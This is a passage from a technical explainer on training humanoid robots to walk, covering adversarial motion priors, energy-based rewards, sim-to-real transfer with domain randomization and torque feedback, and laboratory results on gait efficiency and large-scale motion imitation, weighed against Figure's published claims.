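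The discriminator sees two consecutive moments, a thirtieth of a second apart. Its inputs are the joint angles and speeds, the speed of the pelvis, and the positions of the hands and feet. They don't include the clip or the point in the stride that the moments came from. In each round of training, the simulated characters first move around under the current policy while the program records them. The discriminator gives every pair of moments a score $D$, which the program converts into a style reward:

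$$r^{\text{style}} = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big].$$

A score of 1 earns the full reward of 1, a score of 0 earns 0.75, and a score of −1 earns nothing. The program adds this reward, with equal weight, to the reward for the task, such as keeping to a commanded speed. It then updates the discriminator to score human movements closer to 1 and simulated ones closer to −1. Finally, PPO updates the policy, and the next round begins.

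At first, the discriminator can easily distinguish the characters' motion from the human recordings because the characters flail. Once they stop flailing, only finer differences remain, such as a knee that bends too early, and the policy can gain more style reward only by removing those too. This adversarial training is notoriously unstable. Peng and colleagues found that their most important safeguard was a penalty that stops the discriminator's scores from changing too sharply around the human examples.

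AMP copies a single clip less exactly than tracking does. With the timing aligned, a walking character's joints were on average 3.0 cm from their recorded positions with AMP and 1.8 cm with DeepMimic's tracking method. But AMP is more flexible. Trained on 56 clips from eight people, about seven minutes of motion, a simulated character walked at around 1 m/s, jogged at 2.5 m/s and ran at 4.5 m/s, without explicit rules for when to switch gaits. When trained on walking clips alone, it never ran and couldn't reach the higher speeds.

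The method can fail when a policy copies only a few of the examples or avoids the movement altogether. One character that was supposed to learn a front flip shuffled forwards instead, because that kept it from falling. The discriminator also receives no information about forces, so it can classify a hard landing as human. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025), which used AMP on a humanoid, found that the robot still needed separate rewards for foot height and for not stumbling. Without either, it stepped faster and hit the ground with spikes of force that could have damaged the hardware.

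### Using the prior for some gaits only

Wu, Wang and colleagues argued in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026) that AMP should be switched on or off depending on the gait. They trained a two-legged robot with 12 motors and no upper body to walk, goose-step, climb stairs, run and jump. They used AMP for walking, goose-stepping and stair climbing because these gaits are regular and depend on stability. They left it out for running and jumping because a discriminator trained on few explosive movements would penalise the robot for making them.

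The size of the effect depends on one setting that scales the AMP reward and another that sets its share of the total. AMP could contribute at most 0.06 to the reward at each moment for walking and stairs, and up to 0.18 for goose-stepping, which has a very particular style. All the gaits except jumping also tracked a simple wave-shaped reference for the hips and knees, so the same policy could both follow a reference trajectory and use a motion prior.

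Wu and colleagues estimate success rates of 95% for walking, 97% for goose-stepping, 85% for stairs, 96% for running and 83% for jumping. They also say that using AMP selectively worked better than using it throughout. But their training curves compare goose-stepping with AMP to jumping without it, so they can't separate AMP's effect from the difference between the tasks. For running, they argue only that a strong prior would probably have produced something like a fast walk.

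That is plausible, since Lin and colleagues found that their AMP policy had a natural posture but changed its movements only modestly as the commanded speed rose. But adding good running clips may be a simpler remedy than switching AMP off. The animated character in the original AMP work ran well only when its examples included running, so a lack of good running clips would explain the problem just as well as a fault in the method.

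### What Figure's wording suggests

Figure's description fits both methods. Figure says it rewarded the robot for mimicking "human walking reference trajectories", which sounds like frame-by-frame tracking, since a trajectory is a sequence of poses over time. In the next sentence, it calls these trajectories "a prior over the walking styles" available to the policy, which sounds more like AMP.

The first phrase is probably the better clue, because it describes what the robot earned reward for. Engineers also use "prior" loosely for anything that steers training towards one kind of solution, which includes tracking a recording. But this is weak evidence. Figure never mentions a discriminator or a phase clock, and it could have combined the two methods, as Wu's team later did. The videos don't help much either, since both methods can produce a walk with heel strikes and arm swing.

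### The case for saving energy instead

Some researchers think robots shouldn't copy people at all. Fu and colleagues argue from biology. Animals spend a large share of their energy on moving, so evolution should have favoured efficient gaits. Horses, for example, change from a walk to a trot to a gallop at about the speeds where each begins to use the least energy. If natural gaits arise from saving energy, engineers can train a robot to save energy too and let it find its own gait. A gait copied from a person may look realistic, but it isn't fitted to the robot's body.

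The obvious objection is that the cheapest thing a robot can do is stand still. Their reward prevents this with a bonus for staying upright that grows with the commanded speed. Leaving out small penalties for drifting sideways and turning, it is

$$r = 20\,v^* - 20\,|v - v^*| - 0.04\,P,$$

where $v^*$ is the commanded speed, $v$ the actual speed and $P$ the mechanical power in watts. A robot that stands still earns exactly zero, because the speed penalty cancels the bonus. One that moves at the right speed earns a positive reward as long as it uses less than 500 joules per metre, and the less it uses, the more it earns. The formula doesn't mention feet, knees or the order of steps. The ground also shapes the gait, however, since Fu's team trained on bumpy terrain so that the robot would have to lift its feet.

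Supporters of copying human motion can also cite energy use. Peng and colleagues suggest in *AMP* that natural movements already have useful properties such as safety and efficiency, even if nobody can write them down. Copying would then help a robot reach a gait that trial and error might never find. The disagreement is about how far this efficiency carries over to a different body. Tendons reduce the energy a person needs to push off, but a robot without them may get no such reduction, and its most efficient gait might not look human at all.

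"Natural" therefore has two meanings. For Fu and colleagues, it means suited to the body that is moving, while for Figure it means resembling a person. Minimising energy directly favours gaits that suit the body, but it helps at best indirectly with looking human, so a company that wants heel strikes because people like how they look cannot rely on it to produce them.

*Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) uses no recordings of human motion, but rewards features that biomechanists consider useful in human walking: a straight knee during stance, a strong push-off, and arm swing that offsets the rotation of the legs. Engineers can then include only the features that should help a robot. However, they have to know which features matter and write a reward term for each, which is work that recordings were supposed to save.

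Figure combined imitation with a power penalty, and the balance between them depends on weights it hasn't published. *ECO* (2026) avoids some of the guesswork by taking energy and the reference motion out of the reward and treating them as limits. An engineer can set a maximum for power and a maximum distance from the reference, rather than deciding that a watt is worth 0.001 points, and training searches for the best walk within both limits. In the worked example, a limit of 275 W would rule out the human-like walk at 300 W. The robot would have to find a human-like walk that stays within the limit or, if there isn't one, the engineer would have to accept a looser resemblance.

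## How a controller trained in simulation works on real robots

Every physical robot differs a little from the simulated one its policy trained on. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap, and it can make a robot fall even if the simulated one had stopped falling. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it reinforces any behavior that earns reward, including behavior that works only because of mistakes in the simulator. If simulated feet grip the floor too well, the policy may learn a push-off that makes a real foot slip.

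*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the differences between simulation and reality from the loss of performance they cause. No simulator can remove these differences entirely, but a policy that tolerates them can still walk well. Figure credits two measures for its controller's success on real robots. Domain randomization teaches the policy to tolerate differences by varying the simulated robots and their surroundings, and torque feedback makes the real motors behave more like the simulated ones.

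### Where simulation and robot differ

Most simulators assume that a motor delivers the requested torque exactly and at once. Real robots usually have a gearbox between motor and joint, which multiplies the motor's torque but loses some of it to friction:

$$\tau_{\text{joint}} = r\,\tau_{\text{motor}} - \tau_{\text{friction}},$$

where $r$ is the gear ratio. With a ratio of 100, a motor torque of 0.45 Nm should give 45 Nm at the joint, but 5 Nm of friction would leave only 40. *UKF-Based Sensor Fusion for Joint-Torque Sensorless Humanoid Robots* (2024) reports that friction uses up a large part of the motor's torque in harmonic drives, a compact type of gearbox common in humanoids.

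The available torque also changes as the robot walks. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery, so less current flows when the joint turns fast. The battery's voltage drops under heavy load, and motors may weaken as they heat up. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) prepared its running policy for these losses by making the simulated motors lose torque during each attempt.

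Delay matters because a walking robot's legs move quickly. If a knee turns at 5 radians per second and a command arrives 10 milliseconds late, the knee will have turned about 3° in that time.

Simulators also usually treat limbs and joints as rigid, while real limbs bend and gears have slack. *On the Passivity-Based Impedance Control of Flexible Joint Robots* (Ott, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008) gives the stiffness of the lower joints in a German research arm as 10,000–15,000 Nm per radian. A load of 40 Nm would twist such a joint by only about 0.2°, but a springy joint can also vibrate.

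Contact with the floor is harder to simulate. Real soles deform, and their friction depends on how fast they slide, but simulators often model the contact as a few points with simple springs. The resulting errors probably matter more for a heel-first walk than for a flat-footed one, because a robot walking heel-first lands on a small part of its sole.

Sensors also introduce errors. The motion sensor a robot uses to determine which way is up can drift, and its errors may depend on temperature and movement, whereas many simulators only add random noise of a fixed size. Figure's walking policy avoids the problem of simulating realistic images, but that problem matters for its later camera-based stair climbing.

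Two robots of the same model are never identical. Their parts vary within manufacturing tolerances and wear at different rates, so even a perfect simulation of one robot would be slightly wrong for another.

### Training one policy for many bodies

Before applying domain randomization, engineers match the simulation to the robot as closely as they can. *Booster Lab* (2026), a training system for the Booster T1 humanoid, measures how much torque the real motors produce at different speeds and gives the simulated motors the same limits. Engineers then choose a range for each quantity they are unsure of. The table gives the main ranges from *SSR* (2026), which trains a humanoid to cross varied terrain. The reasons in the right-hand column mostly follow *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025).

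| Quantity | Range in *SSR* | What it prepares the policy for |
|---|---|---|
| Mass added to the trunk | −2 to +12.5 kg | Loads and errors in the robot's weight |
| Trunk's centre of mass | Up to 10 cm off in each direction | Uneven weight distribution |
| Mass of each body part | 90–110% of normal | Differences between parts |
| Motor strength | 80–120% of normal | Motors that deliver too much or too little torque |
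| Joint stiffness and damping | 90–110% of normal | Joints that respond differently to commands |
| Friction coefficient of the ground | 0.2 to 1.25 | Slippery and rough floors |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 2 control steps | Slow communication and computing |
| Pushes | Up to 0.4 m/s, every 12 seconds | Bumps and shoves |

At the start of an attempt, the program draws a value from each range for each simulated robot. One robot might carry an extra 8 kg on a slippery floor with motors at 85% strength, while another is light and strong and has plenty of grip. They all use the same policy, which usually isn't told which values they have. PPO pools their experience, so training looks for the policy with the highest average reward over all the variants:

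$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\big[J(\theta, p)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, $p$ for one set of values drawn from the ranges $P$, and $J$ for the discounted sum of rewards. If the ranges are wide enough, the real robot amounts to one more variant of the simulated robots the policy trained on.

A policy that must work on every variant may become cautious. In the earlier worked example, the human-like walk earned a total of 105 and the shuffle 90. Suppose the shuffle works on every simulated robot, but the human-like walk makes 20% of them fall immediately and earns nothing on those. Its average drops to 84, so training favours the shuffle. This happens whenever the human-like walk fails on more than about one variant in seven. Including unrealistic bodies in the simulation could therefore make every real robot shuffle.

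A policy with some memory can partly avoid this. A heavy robot responds more slowly to the same command than a light one, so the policy can roughly infer what kind of body it is controlling and adjust its steps. Figure doesn't say whether its network has memory.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, measured how the width of the ranges affects walking. They trained policies for TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg, and tested them in a second simulator with different physics. The error in forward speed was 0.20 m/s with their preferred ranges and 0.27 m/s with wider ranges, which let the mass of each body part vary from 40% to 160% of normal. They attribute losses from wide ranges to cautious behaviour. Narrow ranges, with masses from 80% to 120%, produced an even larger error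 of 0.35 m/s. Too little variation can therefore increase the error more than too much, and engineers have to find a suitable width by testing.

### Correcting the torque a thousand times a second

The spring-like controller that turns the policy's target angles into torque usually follows this law:

$$\tau_{\text{cmd}} = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q,$$

where $q$ is the joint's angle, $\dot q$ its speed, $K_p$ the stiffness and $K_d$ the damping. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the second acts like a brake. With a stiffness of 200 Nm per radian, a motionless joint that is 0.2 radians (11.5°) from its target gets a command of 40 Nm.

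Suppose a knee needs 40 Nm to hold up the body, but its motor delivers only 90% of the torque it is commanded to produce. A 40 Nm command then produces only 36 Nm, and the knee bends another 1.3° before the "spring" has stretched enough to make up the shortfall.

Torque feedback measures the torque that arrives and adds a correction to the motor's input. Figure hasn't published its control law, but a standard one, which Ott and colleagues write in a slightly different form, is

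$$\tau_{\text{input}} = \tau_{\text{cmd}} + K\,(\tau_{\text{cmd}} - \tau_{\text{measured}}).$$

With a gain $K$ of 4 and the same weak motor, the torque settles where

$$\tau = 0.9\,\big[40 + 4\,(40 - \tau)\big], \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau = \frac{180}{4.6} \approx 39.1 \text{ Nm}.$$

The controller now commands 43.5 Nm, and the motor delivers 39.1 Nm. The torque stays just below 40 Nm because without any error there would be no correction, but the knee's extra bend shrinks from 1.3° to about 0.25°.

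Feedback also makes robots behave more alike. A second robot whose motor delivers 80% of its input would produce 32 Nm without feedback and 38.1 Nm with it. The difference between the two robots falls from 4 Nm to 1 Nm, so the policy has less variation to handle.

The loop has to be fast because the torque needed changes throughout a step. If the policy sets a new target 50 times a second, a loop running 1,000 times a second can make 20 corrections per target. A higher gain would reduce the error further, but any delay in the loop would then make the controller overcorrect, which can shake the joint.

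The correction also depends on an accurate torque measurement. If the sensor in the example read 5% too high, the torque would settle at 37.7 Nm instead of 39.1 Nm. Measuring the motor's current is cheap, but it misses friction in the gearbox. Ott and colleagues explain that engineers can instead fit a torque sensor at the joint or measure the position on both sides of the flexible transmission. Figure doesn't say which method it uses. No torque loop can help when the motor is already at its limit or the foot is slipping.

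An older experiment suggests that randomization alone may not be enough for a heavy robot. In *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback*, Singh, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared three policies on HRP-5P, a 105 kg humanoid whose motors often missed the requested torque. The first policy was trained with perfect simulated motors, and the robot's feet collided with each other. The second was trained with simulated motors that lost a randomly varying amount of torque as they turned. It seemed robust in simulation, but the real robot's feet still collided. The third was trained the same way but also received the measured motor current. With this policy, the robot walked several metres and crossed obstacles up to 2 cm high.

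This supports Figure's decision to combine randomization with feedback, although Singh's team sent the measurement to the policy itself, 40 times a second, rather than to a faster loop below it. HRP-5P already had a separate loop correcting its motor current, but large errors remained. We therefore can't judge how accurate Figure's loop is from the fact that it runs a thousand times a second.

### What "no tuning" covers

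Engineers can use real robots to develop a policy and still achieve zero-shot transfer. Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe ends with testing the policy on hardware, adjusting the simulation to match the results and training again. If the fifth version works immediately, its developers can truthfully call that zero-shot, even though the first four failed. Figure says its policies transfer "without additional tuning", but doesn't say how many earlier versions it tried or how much it measured its motors beforehand. The most important benefit for a fleet is that Figure can copy a working policy to every robot at almost no cost.

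### Disturbing the joints directly

In March 2026, Cha and colleagues proposed an alternative to domain randomization, which varies simulator settings such as mass and friction. They start from the equations of motion, which relate the torques at a robot's joints to its movement. If a real leg is heavier than the simulated one, it accelerates less, as if an extra torque were opposing it. Any error in the simulation can be written as an extra torque, including forces on the body as a whole. Domain randomization therefore adds disturbances in effect, but only those that the simulator's settings can produce. If a simulator has no setting for springy gears, for example, randomizing its settings can't prepare a policy for them.

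Cha's team produced the disturbances with a small neural network instead:

$$\tau_{\text{total}} = \tau_{\text{policy}} + \sigma \tanh\big(f_\phi(s)\big).$$

The network $f_\phi$ takes the simulated robot's state, $s$, and outputs an extra torque for each joint, which the limit $\sigma$ keeps below 50 Nm. It also pushes the body with up to 80 N. The program never trains this network but gives it new random weights $\phi$ at the start of each attempt, so the policy has to work on a body that responds differently each time. Half the simulated robots have no disturbance, which Cha and colleagues found necessary for learning a proper gait.

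Several simulated tests compared this method with ordinary randomization. In one, 2,048 robots had the variations that ordinary randomization had used in training. The controller trained with ordinary randomization succeeded 94.1% of the time. The controller trained with the new method succeeded 99.7% of the time, although it had trained without most of those variations. When the ranges were 10% wider and the floor friction varied more, the rates fell to 89.5% and 98.4%.

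The difference was larger for an error that neither policy had been trained on. Cha's team added springs to the joints and commanded the robot to walk at 0.8 m/s. The policy trained with ordinary randomization stopped making progress, while the new one averaged 0.36 m/s. But the ordinary policy was a weak baseline, since it reached only 0.42 m/s without the springs, and another team might have tuned it better.

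The tests on the physical TOCABI are more relevant to Figure. Policies from both methods worked on the laboratory's uneven, slippery floor without further training, and followed speed commands about equally well. TOCABI's gearboxes have a ratio of 100:1, which makes its joints particularly hard to simulate. If ordinary randomization can work on such a robot, Figure's claim that its policy needed no tuning is quite believable.

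But the result changed when the robot had to cross a gym mat 6 cm thick, with different, heavier feet and extra batteries on its body. All the policies trained with ordinary randomization fell, while all those trained with the new method stayed up. The test used one robot, one mat and about three policies per method, and it can't separate the effect of the mat from that of the added weight. Still, the policies that fell had worked zero-shot on the laboratory floor, so Figure's claim could hold for the floors it tried but not for a thick carpet.

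### Learning after the robot is built

Another approach is to let the robot keep learning. Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (October 2026) did this in *SHOES* with a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, after fitting it with shoes. The shoes changed its weight, grip and foot shape, but the policy had been trained for bare feet.

One method freezes the original policy, which has about 190,000 adjustable numbers, and adds two small modules with about 5,600 in total. At first the modules change nothing, so the robot starts with the walk it already has. It then practises for 30,000 steps of the control program, or ten minutes at 50 steps a second, while PPO adjusts the modules. A separate program picks speed commands that keep the robot inside a marked area.

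In simulation, shoes cut the robot's speed in the commanded direction to 67% of its barefoot speed, averaged over 24 combinations of speed and direction. After practice, it recovered to 93.5%. The physical test covered only walking backwards at 0.3 m/s, a command the simulated robot had followed especially badly. Wearing shoes, the physical robot reached 33% of the commanded speed before practice and 83% after.

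The barefoot result is more important for Figure's claim. With no shoes and no extra training, the physical robot walked, but at only 50% of the commanded speed. Ten minutes of practice more than made up the difference, even with shoes on. A video of the barefoot robot might have looked like a complete success. Figure's robots may likewise walk without tuning and still fall short of their commanded speed.

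The comparison is limited because a four-legged robot is much easier to balance than a humanoid and the hardware test used a single command. Practice would also be harder for a robot like Figure 02. Tsuruhara and colleagues had no falls that required an emergency stop during training, but if a robot does fall, a person has to stand it up again, which is much harder with a 70 kg humanoid than with a Go2.

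Because the original policy stays frozen during continued learning, a company could in principle use one main network for all its robots and store a small correction for each robot that needs it.

### From ten robots to thousands

Figure's video of ten robots running the same network is evidence that the policy can handle the differences among them. A video of one robot would be weaker evidence, because a policy that depended on the quirks of one machine would probably have failed on some of the others.

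But even after ten successes, up to three in ten of Figure's other robots could need adjusting. That estimate assumes Figure picked the ten at random, and Figure doesn't say how it picked them or how worn they were. Ten new robots from one production batch could be much more alike than thousands that have worked for different lengths of time and had different repairs.

Two robots of the same model can differ enough that a policy works on one and usually fails on the other. *SPACE* (2026) reports that a policy succeeded in 98% of attempts on the robot arm that had supplied its training data, but in only 18% on another arm of the same model. The suspected causes were wear, manufacturing variation and small differences in setup, such as cable tension. That policy had learned to copy low-level commands recorded on a single arm, while Figure's learned from thousands of simulated robots with deliberately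 varied bodies. There is therefore no reason to expect such a large drop in performance from Figure's robots, though the result is a reason to check many of them.

*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a single policy that controlled seven physical humanoids without further training, after learning from simulated humanoids with different joints and physical properties. Those differences are far greater than the ones between two Figure 02s. In simulation, the shared policy earned about 85% of the reward of robot-specific controllers, and some of the larger humanoids lost more performance when it moved to hardware. According to the survey, such studies "rarely examine" how shared learning works across humanoid fleets already in use.

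The thousands of robots that Figure hopes to run may also be a different model from the ten in the video. Figure says in its announcement of Figure 03, the successor to Figure 02, that its first production line will be able to build up to 12,000 humanoids, and that it designed the new robot's motors, batteries, sensors and structure itself. A network trained for Figure 02 would probably need retraining for a robot with different motors and weight. Figure could reuse its training method, but would have to test again how well one network works on every robot.

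## Laboratory experiments on human-like style and energy use

Figure rewarded its simulated robots for imitating people and for using little power, but it published no measurements of how well either worked. Three research teams have tested parts of this combination on other humanoids.

### Cost of transport

A heavy or fast robot naturally uses more power than a light or slow one, so watts alone are a poor way to compare walks. Engineers instead divide the energy used by the robot's weight and the distance it covers, which gives the cost of transport:

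$$\text{CoT} = \frac{E}{m\,g\,d}.$$

Here $E$ is energy, $m$ mass, $g$ gravity and $d$ distance. The units cancel, so the result is a plain number. A cost of 0.45 means the robot uses as much energy as pushing a load the same distance with a steady force equal to 45% of the robot's weight. For a 33 kg robot, that is about 147 joules per metre, or 147 W at 1 m/s.

The result depends heavily on what $E$ includes. The total cost of transport counts everything the battery supplies. The mechanical cost counts only the work at the joints:

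$$E_{\text{mech}} = \sum_t \sum_j |\tau_{j,t}\,\dot q_{j,t}|\,\Delta t,$$

where $\tau$ is a joint's torque, $\dot q$ its speed and $\Delta t$ the length of a time step. The bars mean that braking counts as much as driving, so a motor that absorbs 10 joules while lowering a leg adds 10 joules to the cost. Heat in the motors, friction in the gears and the robot's computers add nothing. For a person walking comfortably, the cost is about 0.2 if $E$ is energy from food, but only about 0.05 if it is the work done by the muscles. Numbers from different definitions therefore can't be compared.

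Like a penalty on mechanical power, the mechanical version also flatters a crouching robot.

### Training on an imaginary slope

Passive-dynamic walkers are simple jointed devices that walk down a gentle slope without motors or controllers. Gravity supplies the energy, and their gait can look remarkably human. They can't walk on level ground, but *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) presented three robots that can, using a small amount of motor power instead of a slope.

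In September 2026, Choi and colleagues at Korea University simulated the effect of a downhill slope to train an ordinary Unitree G1, a 33 kg robot with 29 motors. Early in training, the simulator tilts gravity 5° forward whenever the robot has to walk forward, while the floor stays flat. This pushes the G1 in the direction of travel with a force of about 29 newtons. The program also temporarily rewards the robot for moving in the commanded direction at any speed within a wide range, and penalizes positive work, which is the energy that motors put into the movement rather than absorb from it.

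The tilt and the extra rewards then fade to zero, and the last 44% of training uses normal gravity and the ordinary reward. The robot is meant to find an economical gait while gravity is helping and keep it afterwards.

Choi and colleagues tested forward walking in simulation. They trained five policies per condition from different random starting points and measured their mechanical cost of transport at four speeds.

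| Commanded speed | Ordinary training | Full curriculum | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.446 | 0.416 | 6.8% |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.449 | 0.405 | 9.7% |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.502 | 0.436 | 13.2% |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.579 | 0.491 | 15.2% |

The robots followed their speed commands about equally well in both conditions, so they didn't save energy by walking more slowly. Ordinary training already included a small penalty on mechanical power, as Figure's did, so the curriculum reduced energy use further than this penalty did alone.

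At 1 m/s, the work penalty without the tilt reduced energy use by 5.9%, the tilt without the work penalty by 2.1%, and the two together by 9.7%. All three cases included the speed bonus, which saved no energy by itself. But when Choi's team removed the bonus and kept the tilt and the work penalty, the robot either moved on one leg or used much more energy to walk. Rewarding energy savings can evidently produce a poor gait if the other rewards don't keep the robot walking normally.

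The tilt also had to be small and temporary. At 8°, one of three training runs failed. In a separate test without the work penalty, keeping a 5° tilt throughout training doubled the cost of transport at 2 m/s when the robot walked under normal gravity.

### What human recordings added

A second experiment is more relevant to Figure because it added human motion. Choi and colleagues trained four versions of a policy to walk in every direction, with and without the curriculum and with and without an adversarial motion prior (AMP). AMP uses a second network to score how human each short stretch of movement looks. That network learned from 127 clips of people walking, about 14 minutes in total, and its score made up a tenth of the reward. The team trained each version three times. The table shows the results for forward commands.

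| Training | Cost of transport in simulation | Simulated trials without progress | Cost of transport on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.564 | 0.02% | 0.581 |
| Curriculum only | 0.543 | 0.07% | 0.555 |
| Human recordings only | 0.498 | 16.0% | 0.521 |
| Both | 0.459 | 4.6% | 0.436 |

In simulation at matched walking speeds, the recordings alone reduced energy use by 11.7%, the curriculum alone by 3.8%, and the two together by 18.7%. The combined saving was slightly larger than the separate effects would predict, but with only three training runs, the difference could be chance. The saving from the recordings varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points.

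So most of the saving came from imitating people, even though the network that scores style receives no information about energy. The change in gait is the likely reason. Without the recordings, the robot kept its knees more bent and took short, rapid steps, with a full stride lasting 0.31 seconds, or more than six steps a second. With the recordings, a stride lasted 0.47 seconds at the same speeds, and the robot stood more upright and swung its arms more naturally. The motors must speed up and slow down a leg at every step, so taking fewer steps probably saves energy.

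The curriculum hardly changed how the robot's movement looked. Choi and colleagues write that policies trained with and without it are difficult to tell apart by eye, as long as both used the recordings or neither did. A robot can therefore use less energy without moving more like a human.

Imitation also had drawbacks. The policy trained with recordings but no curriculum failed to make progress in 16% of trials, and its average speed error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 m/s, partly because it accelerated more slowly. It also handled sideways commands badly, possibly because all the recordings showed forward walking. The cost of transport excludes trials in which the robot travelled less than half a metre, so the policy's measured efficiency doesn't reflect the trials in which the robot got stuck.

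Learning from the style score was also harder without a long memory. Choi's policies used a recurrent network, which carries information forward between time steps. With a plain network that received only the last five time steps, the robot got stuck in more than 85% of trials when trained with AMP. Without AMP, the robot walked nearly as well with the plain network as with the recurrent one.

### From simulation to the physical G1

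Choi and colleagues then tested one policy of each kind on a physical G1 over 38 passes and 258 metres of steady walking. A safety sling hung above the robot but didn't carry its weight.

On forward commands, the curriculum saved 16.3% when both policies had also learned from human recordings. Without the recordings it saved 4.5%, which is within the spread between individual trials and so isn't good evidence of any saving. On backward commands, the curriculum made almost no difference with or without the recordings.

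The same measurements imply that the recordings alone lowered energy use by 10% for forward, 19% for backward and 17% for sideways walking. The recordings and the curriculum together cut energy use for forward walking by 25% compared with ordinary training.

The reliability of these percentages depends partly on how the team measured distance. The robot couldn't observe its own position, so the team reconstructed its path from the joint angles and the motion sensor, assuming that the standing foot never slipped. In simulation, where the true distance was known, this method recovered 91–100% of it. If it recovered 91% for one policy and 100% for another, their energy use per metre would appear to differ by about 10% even if it were equal. The 10% forward saving from recordings is therefore borderline on hardware, while savings of 16% and 25% are harder to attribute to this error. But each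 cell of the comparison comes from two to six passes by a single policy, and another training run could have produced a better or worse policy.

The hardware energy measurements also aren't matched for speed, which could shift the results in either direction. In simulation, matching the speeds raised the recordings' estimated energy saving from 8.0% to 11.7%.

### Limiting energy on a small robot

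Fu and colleagues argue that saving energy makes a gait natural. If so, a robot should develop human traits without any human recordings. A Beijing team tested something close to this on BRUCE, a 70 cm, 4.8 kg humanoid. They used the method from *ECO*, published in February 2026, which limits both energy use and how far the robot's motion can stray from a reference. In these experiments, the second limit only enforced symmetry, so if the robot lifted its left leg in one situation, it had to lift its right leg in the mirror image.

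Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$J_{\text{reward}} - \lambda_1\,(J_{\text{energy}} - b_1) - \lambda_2\,(J_{\text{symmetry}} - b_2),$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the limits. The program adjusts $\lambda_1$, in effect the price of energy, as training goes on. The price rises while the robot is over its limit and falls towards zero while it is under. The engineer only has to choose $b_1$, which is in joules.

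With ordinary training, BRUCE used about 100 joules in a 24-second attempt at 0.1 m/s. The team tried energy limits from 20 to 100 joules and settled on 60, or 2.5 W, as the best compromise between saving energy and staying upright. An ordinary energy penalty did worse, even though the team tried weights spanning several orders of magnitude. Small weights barely reduced energy use, and large ones made the robot fall.

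The team compared three controllers on the physical robot over ten runs of ten seconds each, at about 0.12 m/s. A controller that calculates its steps in advance used 9.1 W of motor power, ordinary reinforcement learning with an energy penalty used 3.9 W, and the energy-limited policy used 1.7 W. The corresponding mechanical costs of transport were about 1.56, 0.66 and 0.30.

This improvement may be overstated. The team picked runs with similar speeds from a larger set, which makes the comparison fairer, but the chosen runs could happen to favor the energy-limited policy. In simulation, the policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used about 1.4 times as much power as the energy-limited policy, compared with 2.2 times on the physical robot. Some of the extra gap may be due to how well each policy worked on real hardware rather than how efficient its gait was.

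The change in gait is more relevant to Figure. With the energy limit, BRUCE walked with straighter knees and less knee torque, bobbed less and landed more lightly. Ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards for posture and footwork, so those rewards can't explain the difference between the two learned walks.

However, BRUCE did not develop heel-to-toe steps. *ECO* suggests this is because rolling from heel to toe would take extra control effort on BRUCE's hardware, and because the swinging foot would have to rise higher, which uses more energy at the hip and knee. Both explanations are plausible, but the team didn't test them, which it could have done by giving BRUCE different feet.

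BRUCE's ankles may also have been too soft. The team set the ankle stiffness to 1.5 Nm per radian, compared with 10 at the knee, because stiffer ankles became unstable when the foot landed. If BRUCE's toes are 5 cm ahead of its ankle, standing on them takes about 2.4 Nm. The policy would have to command an ankle angle about 90° beyond the real one to produce that much torque. BRUCE also walked slowly, at the equivalent of roughly 0.2 m/s for an adult, and a strong push-off has little benefit at that speed. It could not swing its arms because the team had locked them.

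The symmetry limit also mattered, because the robot walked unnaturally when the team limited only energy. This is some evidence against the idea that efficiency alone produces a natural gait, although BRUCE is only one robot and an unusual one.

### Imitating 611 hours of human motion

At NVIDIA, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a G1 in *SONIC* to follow human recordings frame by frame, with no reward for saving energy. They began with about 700 hours of motion capture, removed movements that the robot couldn't perform, and kept 611 hours, or more than 100 million frames. This is about 2,600 times as much human motion as Choi's team used. The recordings include walking, dancing, fighting and a good deal of acting.

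A recording has a fixed speed, so SONIC uses a second network, the planner, to turn a command such as a speed and direction into 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of new human-like movement. The planner can replace that movement up to ten times a second, so the robot always has an example that suits its current command.

Luo and colleagues varied three things:

| What they varied | Range |
|---|---|
| Human motion | 4, 10, 22 and 100 million frames |
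| Adjustable numbers in the network | 1.2, 16 and 42 million |
| Computing | About 2,000, 9,000 and 21,000 processor-hours |

Success rates rose with all three. The tests used 7,016 clips of kinds of movement absent from training, such as particular dance steps. The smallest network completed 98.0% of them with an average position error of 27.7 mm. The largest, 35 times the size, completed 99.6% with an average error of 23.8 mm. The larger network cut failures to a fifth but reduced the average error by only 14%.

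Scale mostly helped with unfamiliar movements, which matters more for a robot that must do many things than for one that only needs to walk. Similarly, when Luo and colleagues gave more computing power to OpenHomie, a controller trained on rewards for locomotion rather than on tracking, its performance peaked at eight graphics processors and was slightly worse with 32.

They also compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a specialist controller, in simulation at commanded speeds of up to 5 m/s. SONIC stayed upright in 98.5% of runs and OpenHomie in 43.0%. But OpenHomie mostly failed above 2 m/s, which is faster than people walk. At walking speeds, it followed the commanded speed more accurately than SONIC, which became the more accurate of the two at about 2 m/s.

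On a physical G1, SONIC completed 123 of 124 movements, with one attempt at each. The upper body followed the recordings almost as closely as in simulation, with an error of 22.2 mm compared with 21.8 mm. At the feet, where accuracy matters most for heel strike and toe-off, the error rose from 29.0 mm in simulation to 53.7 mm on the robot. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of placing feet precisely on real ground.

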